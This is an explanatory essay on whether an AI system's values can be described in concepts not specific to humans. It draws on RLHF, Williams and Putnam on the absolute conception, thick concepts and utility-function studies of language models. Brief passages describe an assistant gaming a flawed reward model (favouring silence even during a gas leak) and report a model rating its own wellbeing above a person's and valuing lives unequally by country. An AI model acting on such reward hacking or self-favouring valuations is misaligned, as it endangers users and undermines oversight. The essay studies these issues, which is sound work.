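# Describing the values of AI systems in concepts that are not specific to humans

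## What does it mean to describe an AI's values without human-specific concepts?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend and in line with what people value. Researchers and companies usually state these aims in ordinary moral language, such as a chatbot that is helpful, honest and harmless, or a household robot that is considerate. These words developed among humans, who share similar bodies and needs and a long social history, and a speaker who uses one relies on the listener to supply most of its meaning. An AI system has only as much of that background as its training provides. Can people describe what such a system values in terms that do not depend on being human, and could a supervisor still use the description?

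### Values in a trained system

The word "value" has no settled meaning in this field. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with values and finds that 79% neither define nor describe the values in question, while 82% use preferences in their place. The sample probably leans towards preferences, since the team drew it from papers that cite four well-known works, at least three of them about training on human feedback. Annotators also agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined its term. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things a system might follow: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, the preferences that behaviour reveals, the preferences the person would have if rational and informed, the person's interests, and moral values. The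 substitution still matters because these can conflict. For example, an addict's behaviour reveals a preference for something that damages the addict's interests.

Here, a value is a lasting disposition to favour some outcomes or actions over others across many situations. A pattern of refusals by a chatbot that holds across topics, users and phrasings is evidence of a value, though a single refusal is not itself a value.

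This definition requires neither feelings nor consciousness, so using it doesn't require settling the current dispute over whether AI systems have inherent values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) concludes that large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, have an intrinsic value system that researchers can measure. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues instead that current systems have acquired preferences but no inherent values. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) takes a middle position, treating values as a fundamentally human concept but defining AI values, for its experiments, as behavioural traits that a model can express in its output. If a system reliably flatters users when it should correct them, its supervisors need to know, whether the tendency is inherent or acquired.

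The running example is an invented home assistant that handles a family's messages, lights and doors. Its maker trained it on human ratings. When a message arrives at two in the morning for a resident who is asleep, the assistant can wake her or hold the message until breakfast. Over many nights, it wakes her for calls from a hospital and holds parcel notices. It has a value in the sense just given, but it is difficult to state which value that is.

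An assistant of this kind would normally run on a language model, which first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of human writing. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the later training in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer trains the model further on good answers that people have written. People then compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. In one example from a public dataset, two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma", while the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred the longer answer. The developer uses many such choices to train a second network to score answers, so that the answers people prefer tend to score higher. Comparisons help because the scores people give directly are inconsistent,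 as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

A value may therefore be in any of three places. The *preference specification* is the information about what people want that is used in training: ratings, comparisons, written principles or a reward function (a rule that scores what a system does). For the home assistant, it consists of the raters' verdicts on sample nights. The *reward model* is a network that learned from human comparisons to score outputs, and the developer uses its scores to train another model. The *trained model* is the assistant itself, with whatever dispositions it ended up having.

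Not every system has all three in this form. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is a specification written as a long prose description of the character and conduct the company intends for its Claude models. Fortune (2026) reports that the model uses the principles in it during training to critique and revise its own answers, so that the company does not rely on human feedback alone. Other developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, a method Liu and colleagues also cover.

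The raters' verdicts, the reward model and the assistant can differ in what they favour. Raters may have marked down interruptions at night because they pictured trivial messages. The reward model may have learned something cruder, such as giving a higher score to any response that makes no noise. The assistant may then have found behaviour that scores well for reasons nobody intended, a risk that Liu and colleagues give as a reason for the penalty on drift. Similarly, Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always match the company's own document. Anyone who claims that "the assistant values people's sleep" should therefore specify which of the three they mean, because evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

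### Whose interests, and whose concepts

People often confuse the question of whose interests a value covers with the question of whose concepts are used to state it. Gabriel raises the first question when he asks whether AI should consider only people now alive or also those not yet born, and only humans or also animals and other sentient life. Most of the literature does not address it. Smart and colleagues report that 91% of the papers in their sample name no particular group of humans whose values a system should follow. But even a complete answer to the first question would not settle which concepts to use.

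A line of research on considerate machines separates the two in its algebra. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, trained simulated agents to collect materials and build things in a small grid world that other agents would use afterwards. They added to each agent's reward a term for how well the others could expect to do. In condensed form, the reward on finishing a task is

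$$r' = \alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i \, \mathbb{E}\big[V^{(i)}(s')\big]$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward for the task and $s'$ is the state it leaves the world in. $V^{(i)}(s')$ is the total reward agent $i$ can expect to collect from that state onwards, averaged over what the first agent believes about agent $i$'s aims. The factor $\gamma$ discounts future reward, and the weights $\alpha$ are "caring coefficients", one for each agent.

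The $V$ terms apply to anything with aims that a reward can represent, and they don't refer to sleep, manners or a human body. The coefficients determine whose interests count. If they are zero for every other agent except the human residents of a house, the formula expresses a value that favours only humans without using any human-specific concepts.

Conversely, an AI's values can extend well beyond humanity and still be described in human concepts. Anthropic lists the welfare of animals and of all sentient beings among the considerations that Claude should weigh. The same document openly describes Claude with words normally reserved for people, such as "virtue" and "wisdom", because the company expects a model trained on human text to reason with human concepts by default.

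The forum post *Exploring non-anthropocentric aspects of AI existential safety* shows how easily the question of whose interests count merges with the question of which concepts to use. It seeks a formulation of human flourishing that does not put humans at the centre, and suggests that AI systems take the interests of "all sentient beings" into account. This extends whose interests count but does not solve the problem of concepts. The post defines sentience as having subjective experience, assumes that someone can rate the quality of that experience, and grants that the AI systems in question may not be sentient. If they are not, they would have to apply the concept without having any subjective experience of their own.

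A person may believe that only humans matter and still want an AI's values described without relying on the human point of view, perhaps because human terms suggest a similarity between the AI and people that nobody has checked.

### Three kinds of concept

A *human-specific* concept is one that only beings with human senses, needs or culture could readily pick up and apply. Gratitude may be an example. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models learn the values behind people's choices or only surface preferences, started from a philosopher's list of basic moral duties and rewrote each for an AI assistant. It kept justice but dropped gratitude, because it was less clear what a grateful assistant should or should not do, and trial outputs were poor. This was one team's judgement about one word, and a better definition might have made it usable. Human-specificity comes in degrees,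 and some concepts are specific to particular human cultures. The Dutch word *gezelligheid*, a sociable sort of cosiness, has no single English equivalent.

An *agent-general* concept is one that any capable agent could use, whatever its body or history. The usual candidates are "option", "probability" and the expected reward in the formula above. Whether they qualify is unsettled, because philosophers dispute whether any value can be stated without a local point of view. The main reference point in that dispute is Bernard Williams's "absolute conception" of the world.

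A *machine-specific* concept is a distinction that a trained model uses but people have no word for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, give an example from the board game Go. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo surprised expert observers with its 37th move. The three researchers suppose that the move reflected a general pattern that human players had not thought of. The evidence is firmer for chess, where an earlier study extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so people can sometimes learn concepts that were foreign to them.

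Even when a human concept seems to match part of a network, the two may differ. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked the positive or negative tone of a text reasonably well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues expect that what the neuron tracks differs from human sentiment in systematic ways that nobody has yet worked out, and they warn that the familiar label hides the difference.

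Machine-specific concepts are non-human but not neutral. A chess program's categories depend on its architecture, its training games and the objective its designers chose, and a program with a different design might divide the same positions differently. A language model's categories are heavily shaped by human writing, and so by human preoccupations. Replacing "considerate" with a pattern of activity inside one model swaps a concept specific to humans for one that is specific to that model and that no one uses to communicate. A concept that people and one model both use isn't necessarily agent-general either, since the model may have learned it from people.

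### One assistant, three descriptions

The night-time assistant allows a description of each kind.

- "It is considerate."
- "It avoids reducing another agent's options."
- "This internal feature is active."

Most people can apply the word "considerate" at once. They do so using knowledge that the word itself doesn't contain, for example that sleepers dislike being woken, that a hospital seldom calls at two in the morning without cause, and that a parcel can wait.

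The wording about options has a precedent in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024). The paper imagines a robot chef in a shared student kitchen that cleans up after cooking and leaves some milk for others, and states its task as minimising its impact on the future agency and wellbeing of everyone else there. This formula doesn't immediately settle what to do in the bedroom case. Waking the resident leaves her tired and less able to do things tomorrow, but letting her sleep removes her chance to reach the hospital tonight. Either choice reduces her options, so the description needs a ranking of options and a period over which to count them. This will probably require facts about human sleep and illness, but they can be treated as facts about this particular agent, much as a vet learns what distresses a horse without sharing the distress. It remains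 unclear whether the ranking itself can avoid human concepts.

A *feature* is a direction or pattern in a model's internal activity that stands for something the model distinguishes. Suppose an engineer finds one that becomes active whenever the assistant holds back a message. She can measure it precisely without judging whether the assistant is being considerate, but she can't tell from the measurement alone whether the feature stands for sleep, darkness, unimportant senders or the likelihood of a complaint. The feature also need not be the assistant's real value, with "considerate" only a loose description of it. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that strange internal mechanisms do not by themselves make a system's motivations alien, since human behaviour also comes from a messy mix of mechanisms. On his account, what counts is how the whole system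 behaves.

An assistant can fit one of these descriptions without fitting another. If the resident has asked not to be disturbed even for bad news, an assistant that wakes her anyway keeps her options open but is hardly considerate. An assistant that holds every message after midnight may have the same feature active as one that carefully chooses which messages to hold.

### What a description is for

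*Oversight* means predicting, checking, correcting and justifying what an AI system does. We can judge any description of a value by how useful it is for these four tasks.

Prediction matters most in cases that the training did not cover, such as four calls within a minute from an unknown number. Carlsmith accepts that alien motivations make it harder to foresee how a system will apply them. But he thinks a system can be quite strange and still be safe, because its disposition to reject dangerous actions only has to work on the inputs it actually receives. Similarly, an image classifier can be reliable without matching human judgement on every picture. Even so, relying on alien motivations in systems smarter than humans seems extremely dangerous to him.

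A description should also let an overseer detect a bad value. The assistant may hold messages because raters penalised interruptions, in which case it favours the absence of complaints and might stay silent during a gas leak. Anthropic gives this kind of possibility as a reason for human oversight, since imperfect training could leave a version of Claude with harmful values that people would need to identify and correct. The company also observes that clear rules make violations easier to spot, while good judgement adapts better to new situations but is less predictable and harder to evaluate. The rule "Never wake anyone before six except for calls from these numbers" is easy to check although every word in it is ordinary human language, so a description can be precise without being neutral.

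To correct an AI's values, a developer needs a description that identifies something to change. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) criticises principles such as "be helpful, harmless, and honest" because they have no internal structure that defines helpfulness or relates it to harm, so a developer who sees a harmful recommendation has trouble tracing the fault. Plain-language descriptions can still be useful for correction. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), the researchers condense each principle of a behaviour specification into one short phrase, without softening words such as "appropriately". They use the phrase to generate dilemmas, to instruct a model to put that value above all others, and to label which responses an AI should prefer. A description in any vocabulary is adequate for correction if acting on it changes the AI's behaviour in the intended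 direction.

Justification depends on the audience. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany points out that Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude, whereas OpenAI presents its Model Spec as primarily for human readers. The resident who slept through the hospital's call will want to know why she didn't get the message until breakfast. Even an accurate report of a feature's activity would not give her a reason she could accept or dispute.

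## Can a value be stated without the point of view of those who hold it?

People usually give one another reasons in words such as "considerate", "cruel" and "loyal", which reflect the concerns of the people who use them. Could an outsider who shared none of those concerns still tell what the words apply to? Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher, thought that an outsider could learn a lot about the words but could never use them quite as insiders do. He begins his argument by distinguishing more local ways of describing anything from less local ones.

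### A description open to any investigator

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams describes a difficulty with the phrase "the world". If it means the stars, people, grass and tables that we already believe in, then saying that our beliefs describe the world only repeats those beliefs. If it means something behind every possible description, nobody can specify it. He avoids the difficulty by selecting, from among our beliefs, those that depend as little as possible on our own perspective. He calls the resulting picture the "absolute conception" of the world. Any investigators might arrive at it, even ones very different from human beings.

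Williams's standard example is colour. People know that grass is green, but an investigator with different eyes might have no concept of green, and perhaps none of grass. In an earlier book on Descartes, Williams asked readers to imagine the world with no observers in it. A description of that world needs terms for properties such as extension and mass, but it can leave out "green" and "hot", which on his account describe how things look and feel to beings with eyes and skin like ours.

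The distinction is a matter of degree, as Williams explains in *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, a lecture published in 2000. Nobody can describe the world without concepts, and all our concepts are in one sense ours, but some depend more than others on our particular ways of perceiving and understanding things. "Mass" seems to depend on them very little, "green" depends on a type of eye, and "chaste" depends on the customs of particular societies. A representation is minimally dependent if any competent investigators could reach it, whatever their sense organs and cultural background. Williams does not rank such a representation above more local ones, and he thinks it would serve many human purposes badly.

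The absolute conception should also help to explain how creatures like us could come to have it, and why creatures with other senses or histories see things differently. Evolutionary biology and neuroscience already supply part of this explanation. But beliefs and cultures also need explaining, and Williams concedes that explanations of them may remain partly local. He expects the absolute conception to help us understand how we can grasp it, but not necessarily to help alien investigators understand this.

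### Whether the absolute conception can account for meaning

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam based his main objection on that concession. The absolute conception is supposed to be what different investigators would converge on because things really are that way. Investigators converge when they come to hold the same beliefs, and a belief has to be about something. The definition therefore relies on semantic notions, which concern how words and thoughts relate to the things they describe.

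Putnam (1992), in *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, argues that the absolute conception has no room for meaning and reference. Williams models the conception on a perfected physics. He also takes seriously a view he found in W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, that there are no fully determinate facts about what a person's words and thoughts refer to. (Quine said that no fact settles whether "Tabitha" refers to his cat or to the whole universe minus the cat.) A perfected physics could predict the noises someone makes on seeing a lawn, but it could not explain how those noises describe grass, or how its own equations describe anything. Putnam concludes that if facts about meaning hold only from a local perspective, then an absolute conception also exists only from our local perspective.

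Williams replies that this confuses using words that refer to things with explaining how they refer. The absolute conception has to be stated in such words, but he never claimed that it would include the explanation. If semantic relations cannot be described in its terms, it follows only that the philosophy of language is not part of the absolute conception.

Putnam (2001), in *Reply to Bernard Williams' 'Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline'*, answers that Williams has missed the point. Putnam had taken the absolute conception to be a description of the whole world, with no separate perspectival part. On that reading, the fact that John referred to some object must either appear in that description in some form or not be a fact. Putnam gives the example of the statement that the sun is about 93 million miles from the earth. If it describes how things are independently of us, then "the sun"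 must really refer to a certain star, and this is as objective a fact as the distance. He concludes that at least one semantic notion, either "refers" or "true", has to be absolute.

Putnam's answer is strong against the ambitious version of the absolute conception, in which the vocabulary of physics describes everything and also explains how description is possible. But Williams had disowned much of that ambition, and Putnam's answer does not refute his more modest claim that a creature would need to share less of human life to pick up "mass" than to pick up "chaste". This claim assumes that there are facts about which creatures could acquire which concepts, but Putnam seems to have little reason to reject that assumption, since he himself defends objective facts about meaning. *Is Knowledge What It Claims to Be?* (2013) defends the absolute conception, or something close to it, but rejects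 Williams's view that philosophy is bound to remain perspectival. Rejecting this view looks like the natural way to meet Putnam's demand, since it would allow an account of meaning to be less local than Williams supposed.

### Ethical statements can be true and still be local

Williams excludes ethical concepts from the absolute conception because of what would explain agreement about ethics, not because people disagree about it. He allows that all human beings might one day agree. If astronomers everywhere arrive at the same distance to the sun, the best explanation may be that the sun is that far away. He thinks an ethical outlook that everyone shared would need another sort of explanation, which Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, suggests would be historical, sociological or anthropological.

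Ethical statements can still be true. Williams imagines a "hypertraditional" society whose members all use the same ethical concepts and never reflect on them. When they apply one of these concepts to a boy, they do so carefully, and they withdraw the judgement if they turn out to be wrong about the circumstances. If such judgements can be true at all, these people can know that they are true.

A visiting observer understands F but will not call the boy F in his own voice, because he does not share the outlook behind the word. Williams argues that he can still call the locals' statement true, and illustrates this with school slang. Suppose that only members of a school may properly call one of its buildings "Weeds". An outsider can't say "Robertson is at Weeds", but he can report that Smith said so and add that what Smith said is true. The observer of the hypertraditional society is in a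 similar position, except that he has no word of his own for what F picks out.

Putnam doubts that outsiders can stand back in this way. Some traditional communities consider it unchaste for a woman to be alone with her employer in a closed office. People elsewhere would say that she has done nothing unchaste, not that she is unchaste but chastity doesn't matter. Williams could perhaps reply that the community's word expresses a different concept from the English "chaste", so the outsiders are not contradicting anyone. But that would make the local concept even harder to state from outside.

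Colour is local too, but Williams thinks that explaining colour judgements supports them in a way that explaining ethical judgements does not. An account of how colour vision works shows that seeing colours is a reliable way of finding one's way around physical objects. An account of why a society came to prize chastity shows that the concept helps people find their way around one social world, but leaves open whether that world is a good one to live in. People who reflect on this may no longer be able to use the concept. As Moore explains it, they have lost the outlook that made sense of the concept, so they can't make the old judgements, though they may still recognise that those judgements once expressed knowledge.

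Putnam denies that a judgement is true only within the social world of those who need the concept. There could be creatures to whom human ethics did not apply and who could not understand it. Their existence would show that human ethical concepts are local, but it would not settle whether the judgements people make with them are true without qualification.

### Thick concepts

F is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Williams's examples include "coward", "lie", "brutality" and "gratitude". Thin concepts such as "good", "right" and "ought" evaluate but describe very little. Calling someone a coward describes how he behaved, and the facts can show that description to be wrong. It also usually gives people a reason to do something, such as not relying on him. Williams calls thick concepts both "world-guided" and "action-guiding".

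One explanation is that a thick concept has two separable parts, a description and an attitude. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* sets out the standard form of this analysis, which goes back to Charles Stevenson and Richard Hare. On this analysis, "This is X" means that the thing has certain purely descriptive qualities and that the speaker approves or disapproves of it because of them. We should then be able to coin a neutral word for those qualities that applies to exactly the same things as the thick word but expresses no attitude. Croom writes in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* that philosophers who accept this analysis conclude that people can master a thick concept without evaluating anything.

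It may be possible to define "green" without the point of view of those who see it. Putnam cites a proposal by Jonathan Westphal that a surface is green if it reflects little red light relative to light of other colours. An investigator with no colour vision could then find green things with an instrument. Is there a comparable test for cruelty?

Iris Murdoch and, in more detail, John McDowell argued that a value cannot be stated without the point of view of those who hold it. Hilary Putnam describes someone who has studied how people use "cruel" but has never imaginatively entered into the concerns behind it. This student would correctly predict that people call torture cruel, but he would be baffled when they describe an apparent kindness as a subtle form of cruelty, or say that an apparently cruel act was not cruel in the circumstances. For example, a teacher is cruel if she reads out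 a weak pupil's poem with lavish praise, knowing that the class will laugh. A climber who sets a companion's broken leg without anaesthetic isn't cruel, although he causes terrible pain.

McDowell's argument leaves room for a tight connection between evaluation and plain fact. Suppose that two acts alike in every non-evaluative respect must be equally cruel. If $N(x)$ is the complete non-evaluative description of an act $x$, and $C(x)$ records whether it is cruel, then

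$$N(x) = N(y) \;\Rightarrow\; C(x) = C(y)$$

So some function $g$ maps each complete description to the right verdict, with $C(x) = g(N(x))$. But we may be unable to state $g$ in non-evaluative terms except by listing acts one at a time, and such a list gives no guidance about acts that aren't on it. Philosophers therefore call cruelty "shapeless" at the non-evaluative level. Someone who can group the acts correctly does so because she sees what matters about them to people who object to cruelty.

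Williams adopts a cautious form of the argument. He thinks there is no reason to assume that every thick concept has a neutral equivalent, and he finds it very plausible that some have none. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that defenders of the stronger claim, that thick concepts can never be reduced to two parts, must hold that evaluative concepts and properties in general are shapeless. She thinks this also commits them to a radical holism, on which a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, and to particularism, the view that moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles.

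### "Considerate" in neutral terms

The argument is easier to assess with a definition to test. Someone who wanted to define a considerate act without evaluating anything might propose three conditions:

1. The agent expects her action to affect another person.
2. She chooses an action that leaves that person better off, by the person's own preferences, than what she would otherwise have done.
3. She does so at some cost to herself.

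"Preferences" and "cost" may not be fully neutral, but let us suppose we can define them by what people choose. The definition handles ordinary cases well, such as the flatmate who turns her music down at midnight and the one who walks to the shop to replace the milk she finished.

The definition also covers a burglar who takes off his shoes and works slowly so that the family can sleep. He expects to affect them, they prefer a quiet burglary to a noisy one, and the delay increases his risk. People might jokingly call him considerate. The definition also wrongly excludes a man who loves cooking and takes soup to a sick neighbour, because he gives up nothing he minds losing. Dropping the third condition would include him, but it would also include a shopkeeper who cuts prices only to win customers from a rival.

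The shopkeeper example suggests a condition about motive, such as that the agent acts for the other person's sake. A manager might take a demanding project away from a pregnant colleague and do the work himself at weekends. He acts for her sake, and on balance she is glad of the rest, but many people would call that inconsiderate because the decision was hers to make and he never asked her. A host who asks every ten minutes whether his guest is warm enough may also satisfy every condition and still be a nuisance.

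The obvious repairs to the definition exclude acts that wrong the other person, take over a decision that belongs to her, or intrude on her, but each puts an evaluative word back in. Replacing "intrude" with a neutral condition, such as excluding acts she has asked the agent not to do, can fail. When a recently widowed friend says "please don't come", it may be considerate to stay away, to leave a meal at the door or to come anyway. Which of these is considerate depends on the friend and on what she meant, and that is hard to tell without some idea of why grieving people want company or solitude.

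These cases show that some short definitions fail, which is less than the thick-concept argument claims. A longer definition might do better. Definitions by neutral conditions also run into trouble with non-evaluative words, such as "game" or "chair", so the failure alone does not prove that evaluation is the cause. But each time a definition fails, the correction that comes to mind concerns what people owe one another or what deserves respect, which counts in favour of McDowell's view.

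### How far the world guides a thick concept

Scanlon (2003), in *Thickness and Theory*, sees a tension in Williams's account of thick concepts such as "considerate". Williams says that the world guides the use of these concepts, which suggests that judgements using them are objective. But he also says that people need an evaluative outlook to see where the concepts apply. If so, Scanlon argues, the facts guide their use only with the help of that outlook, and anyone who claims that the judgements are objective would also have to claim that the outlook is. For example, two observers may agree on everything that a manager did and on how his colleague felt, but still disagree about whether he was inconsiderate because they disagree about whose decision it was to make.

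Scanlon also doubts that the line between thick and thin is sharp. Ethical theories use concepts such as consent, well-being and privacy, which have a good deal of factual content. He thinks thick concepts differ from thin ones in having a richer evaluative outlook behind them, and that their greater factual content follows from this. Richness is not a virtue in itself, because there are thick concepts nobody should want to use, such as those that presuppose racist views.

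He believes that a theory of right and wrong can explain some thick concepts. Promising is his main example. People often need to rely on what others will do, and have reason to want others to be able to rely on them. One can then ask which principles about creating such expectations nobody could reasonably reject. Those principles explain when a promise binds, and why it can lapse if keeping it proves far more burdensome than anyone could have foreseen. He thinks that "lie" and "murder" probably work similarly, but that honour and chastity do not, since they draw on independent ideals of how a person should live.

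This approach makes a thick concept less local but not neutral. A creature with no practice of promising could follow Scanlon's explanation if it knew what relying on others is, but the explanation still uses "reasonable" and "wrong". "Considerate" seems to fall partly on each side of his division. A principle that nobody could reasonably reject might explain why one should not wake people needlessly. The rest of the concept, including when to pretend not to notice a guest's mistake, belongs to an ideal of manners that varies from place to place.

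### Predicting a word, giving its meaning and having a reason

Someone who offers a neutral description of a value may be claiming that it predicts where people will apply the evaluative word, that it means the same as the word, or that it gives a reason to act. The thick-concept argument affects each claim differently.

The claim about prediction holds in part. Williams insists that an insightful observer who does not share people's values can still learn to anticipate how they will use a concept. To do so, the observer has to grasp the point of the concept in imagination, rather than treat it as an odd way of sorting neutral features. So the argument counts against a rule in neutral terms that gets every new case right, but it is compatible with accurate prediction by someone who understands what the users care about. Even the student who never grasps the point gets the obvious cases right.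 A learner could also approximate the function $g$ from many examples without being able to state it. Whether a learner, human or machine, could approximate it well without grasping the point of the concept is partly an empirical question, and McDowell assumes an answer to it.

The argument is strongest against the claim about meaning. The two-part analysis needs a neutral description that covers the right acts, and if none exists, half of the proposed meaning is missing. Even if a very long formula happened to cover exactly the considerate acts, a person could apply it without knowing why those acts were grouped together. Competent speakers have some idea why, and they use it to explain and dispute hard cases.

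Ramírez Calle's *Between Non-Cognitivism and Realism in Ethics* describes Simon Blackburn's view that thick terms arise when people project their own evaluative reactions onto the world. Someone who holds this view can accept that cruel acts share no neutral feature apart from the reaction they provoke. The neutral description would then be about the people who react, for example that these acts cause this kind of disapproval in this community. Such a description could be accurate and useful for prediction, but it would not mean the same as "cruel". A person who calls a teacher cruel is criticising what the teacher did, and would not withdraw the criticism on learning that most of the community approved.

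The thick-concept argument neither establishes nor refutes the claim about reasons. "She will lose two hours' sleep" is a fairly neutral statement, and for anyone who cares about her it is a reason to be quiet. On Williams's view, as Moore reports it, all of a person's reasons rest on some motivation that person has, so the statement gives no reason to someone who doesn't care. The same is true of thick words. An anthropologist may know exactly which acts a village calls unchaste, and why the villagers mind, without having any reason of her own to avoid those acts.

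Scanlon reaches a related conclusion from what he calls the "no escape thesis". When people ask why they should take one of their values seriously, they answer by relying on other values that they are not questioning at that moment. A justification therefore always ends in a judgement that something is worth caring about. He denies that this makes the value depend on whether people happen to care. The judgement is about what deserves concern, and a complete neutral account of someone's dispositions would not settle it.

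## Which vocabularies for values could apply to any agent?

The neutral definitions of "considerate" failed because they had to match a word that people already use. Someone could instead describe an AI's values with concepts that any agent needs to make choices, such as ranking, probability and option. Economists and computer scientists have developed several such vocabularies, and other writers have tried to widen the concept of value to cover animals or minds in general. With each proposal, a person still has to supply something before the description fits a particular system.

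### Utility functions

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If an agent can rank every pair of outcomes on a finite list, and its rankings never form a cycle, such a function exists. The numbers represent only the order, so assigning three outcomes 1, 2, 3 or 1, 2, 500 describes the same preferences.

Most real choices are between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries yield a more informative function if they meet four conditions:

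- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers $L$ to $M$ and $M$ to $N$, it prefers $L$ to $N$.
- Continuity: if it prefers $L$ to $M$ and $M$ to $N$, it regards some mixture of $L$ and $N$ as exactly as good as $M$.
- Independence: if it prefers $L$ to $M$, it also prefers a mixture of $L$ and $N$ to the same mixture of $M$ and $N$.

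An agent that meets all four chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some function $U$ of the outcomes:

$$L \succsim M \iff \mathbb{E}_L[U] \ge \mathbb{E}_M[U]$$

People often violate independence in experiments, so the theorem describes an idealised agent.

Suppose the night-time assistant distinguishes three outcomes: the resident sleeps and misses nothing, she wakes, or she sleeps through an urgent call. We give the first a utility of 1 and the last a utility of 0. If the assistant is indifferent between waking her for certain and a gamble with a 99% chance of the first outcome and a 1% chance of the last, then waking her has a utility of 0.99. We can now predict that it will hold any message with less than a 1% chance of being urgent.

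The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. Replacing $U$ with $aU + b$, for any positive $a$, leaves every choice the same, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the weather the same. With $a = 100$ and $b = -50$, the three utilities become 50, 49 and −50. So a negative utility means nothing on its own, and neither does one outcome having twice the utility of another. Ratios of differences are meaningful because they stay the same when the scale changes. On either scale, the drop from waking to a missed urgent call is 99 times the drop from undisturbed sleep to waking.

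Two agents' utilities also have no common unit. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' formula for considerate agents adds up the expected rewards of several agents, so its caring coefficients have to convert between the agents' scales as well as determine whose interests count.

The four conditions don't refer to human beings, but a utility function needs a list of outcomes, and someone has to describe them in some *ontology*, the set of things and distinctions an agent uses to model the world. The example relied on the word "urgent", which is about as specific to humans as "considerate". Complete physical descriptions of the house would avoid the word, but nobody could write down a utility function over them, just as nobody could write down the function that takes neutral descriptions of acts to verdicts about cruelty.

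The conditions have little content until someone decides which outcomes count as the same. Suppose the assistant chooses a chime over a flashing light, a flashing light over a phone call, and a phone call over a chime. These choices are circular only if a chime counts as the same outcome whether the alternative was a light or a phone call. An overseer who calls the assistant incoherent is judging that this difference doesn't matter, and the theorem provides no basis for that judgement.

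### Utilities fitted to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models choose coherently enough for a utility function to describe their choices. They assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The team usually repeated each question ten times and swapped the order of the options.

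Since the answers were not always consistent, the researchers gave each outcome an average utility $m$ and a variance $v$, and chose the values that best fitted the choices. The probability that a model picks $x$ over $y$ is then

$$\Phi(z), \quad \text{where } z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes are one unit apart and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should pick the better one about 84% of the time.

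Larger models were more coherent on every main measure. They chose more decisively, which the team treated as a rough sign of completeness. The chance that a model's preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes were circular fell below 1% in the largest models. Fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately.

The scale of these utilities comes from how consistently a model chooses, whereas in the theorem it comes from gambles. So the researchers also checked whether a model's utility for a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, matched the average utility of its possible results. The mismatch shrank as models became more capable. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

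Mazeika and colleagues also calculated how much of one good a model would exchange for another. For each good $X$, such as lives saved in a particular country, they fitted a curve to the utilities of different quantities $N$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

They then looked for quantities of two goods with equal utility. By this measure, GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, valued one life in Japan about as highly as ten in the United States. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The ten-to-one rate depends on the shape of the utility curves, not on a trade that the model explicitly accepted. The curves imply that saving 100 people rather than 10 adds only as much utility as saving 10 rather than one.

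Researchers can use a utility function to change a model as well as to describe it. In one study, they simulated a citizens' assembly by having a language model answer as people with profiles from US census data, then trained a small model to match the assembly's choices. The small model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The training targets were still choices between English sentences.

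This reliance on English makes the results hard to interpret. A language model has no use for a kayak, so its answer may reflect either what it favours or what it expects a person to favour. The fitted utilities of different models also became more similar as the models grew, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect overlapping training data is the cause. If so, the models' agreement is not evidence that every capable agent would rank the outcomes this way.

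### How stable the fitted utilities are

A model that has to answer A or B has no direct way to express indifference. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models sometimes chose "A" whichever outcome it stood for, and argued that this was how they expressed it. When each pair is presented in both orders, each outcome is then chosen about 50% of the time, as it should be if the model is indifferent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) supports this reading with choices between investments. Position had no effect when one investment was better in every respect. It decided 14% of choices that traded a higher return against a higher risk, and 42% of those in which a model's fitted utilities for the two options were equal.

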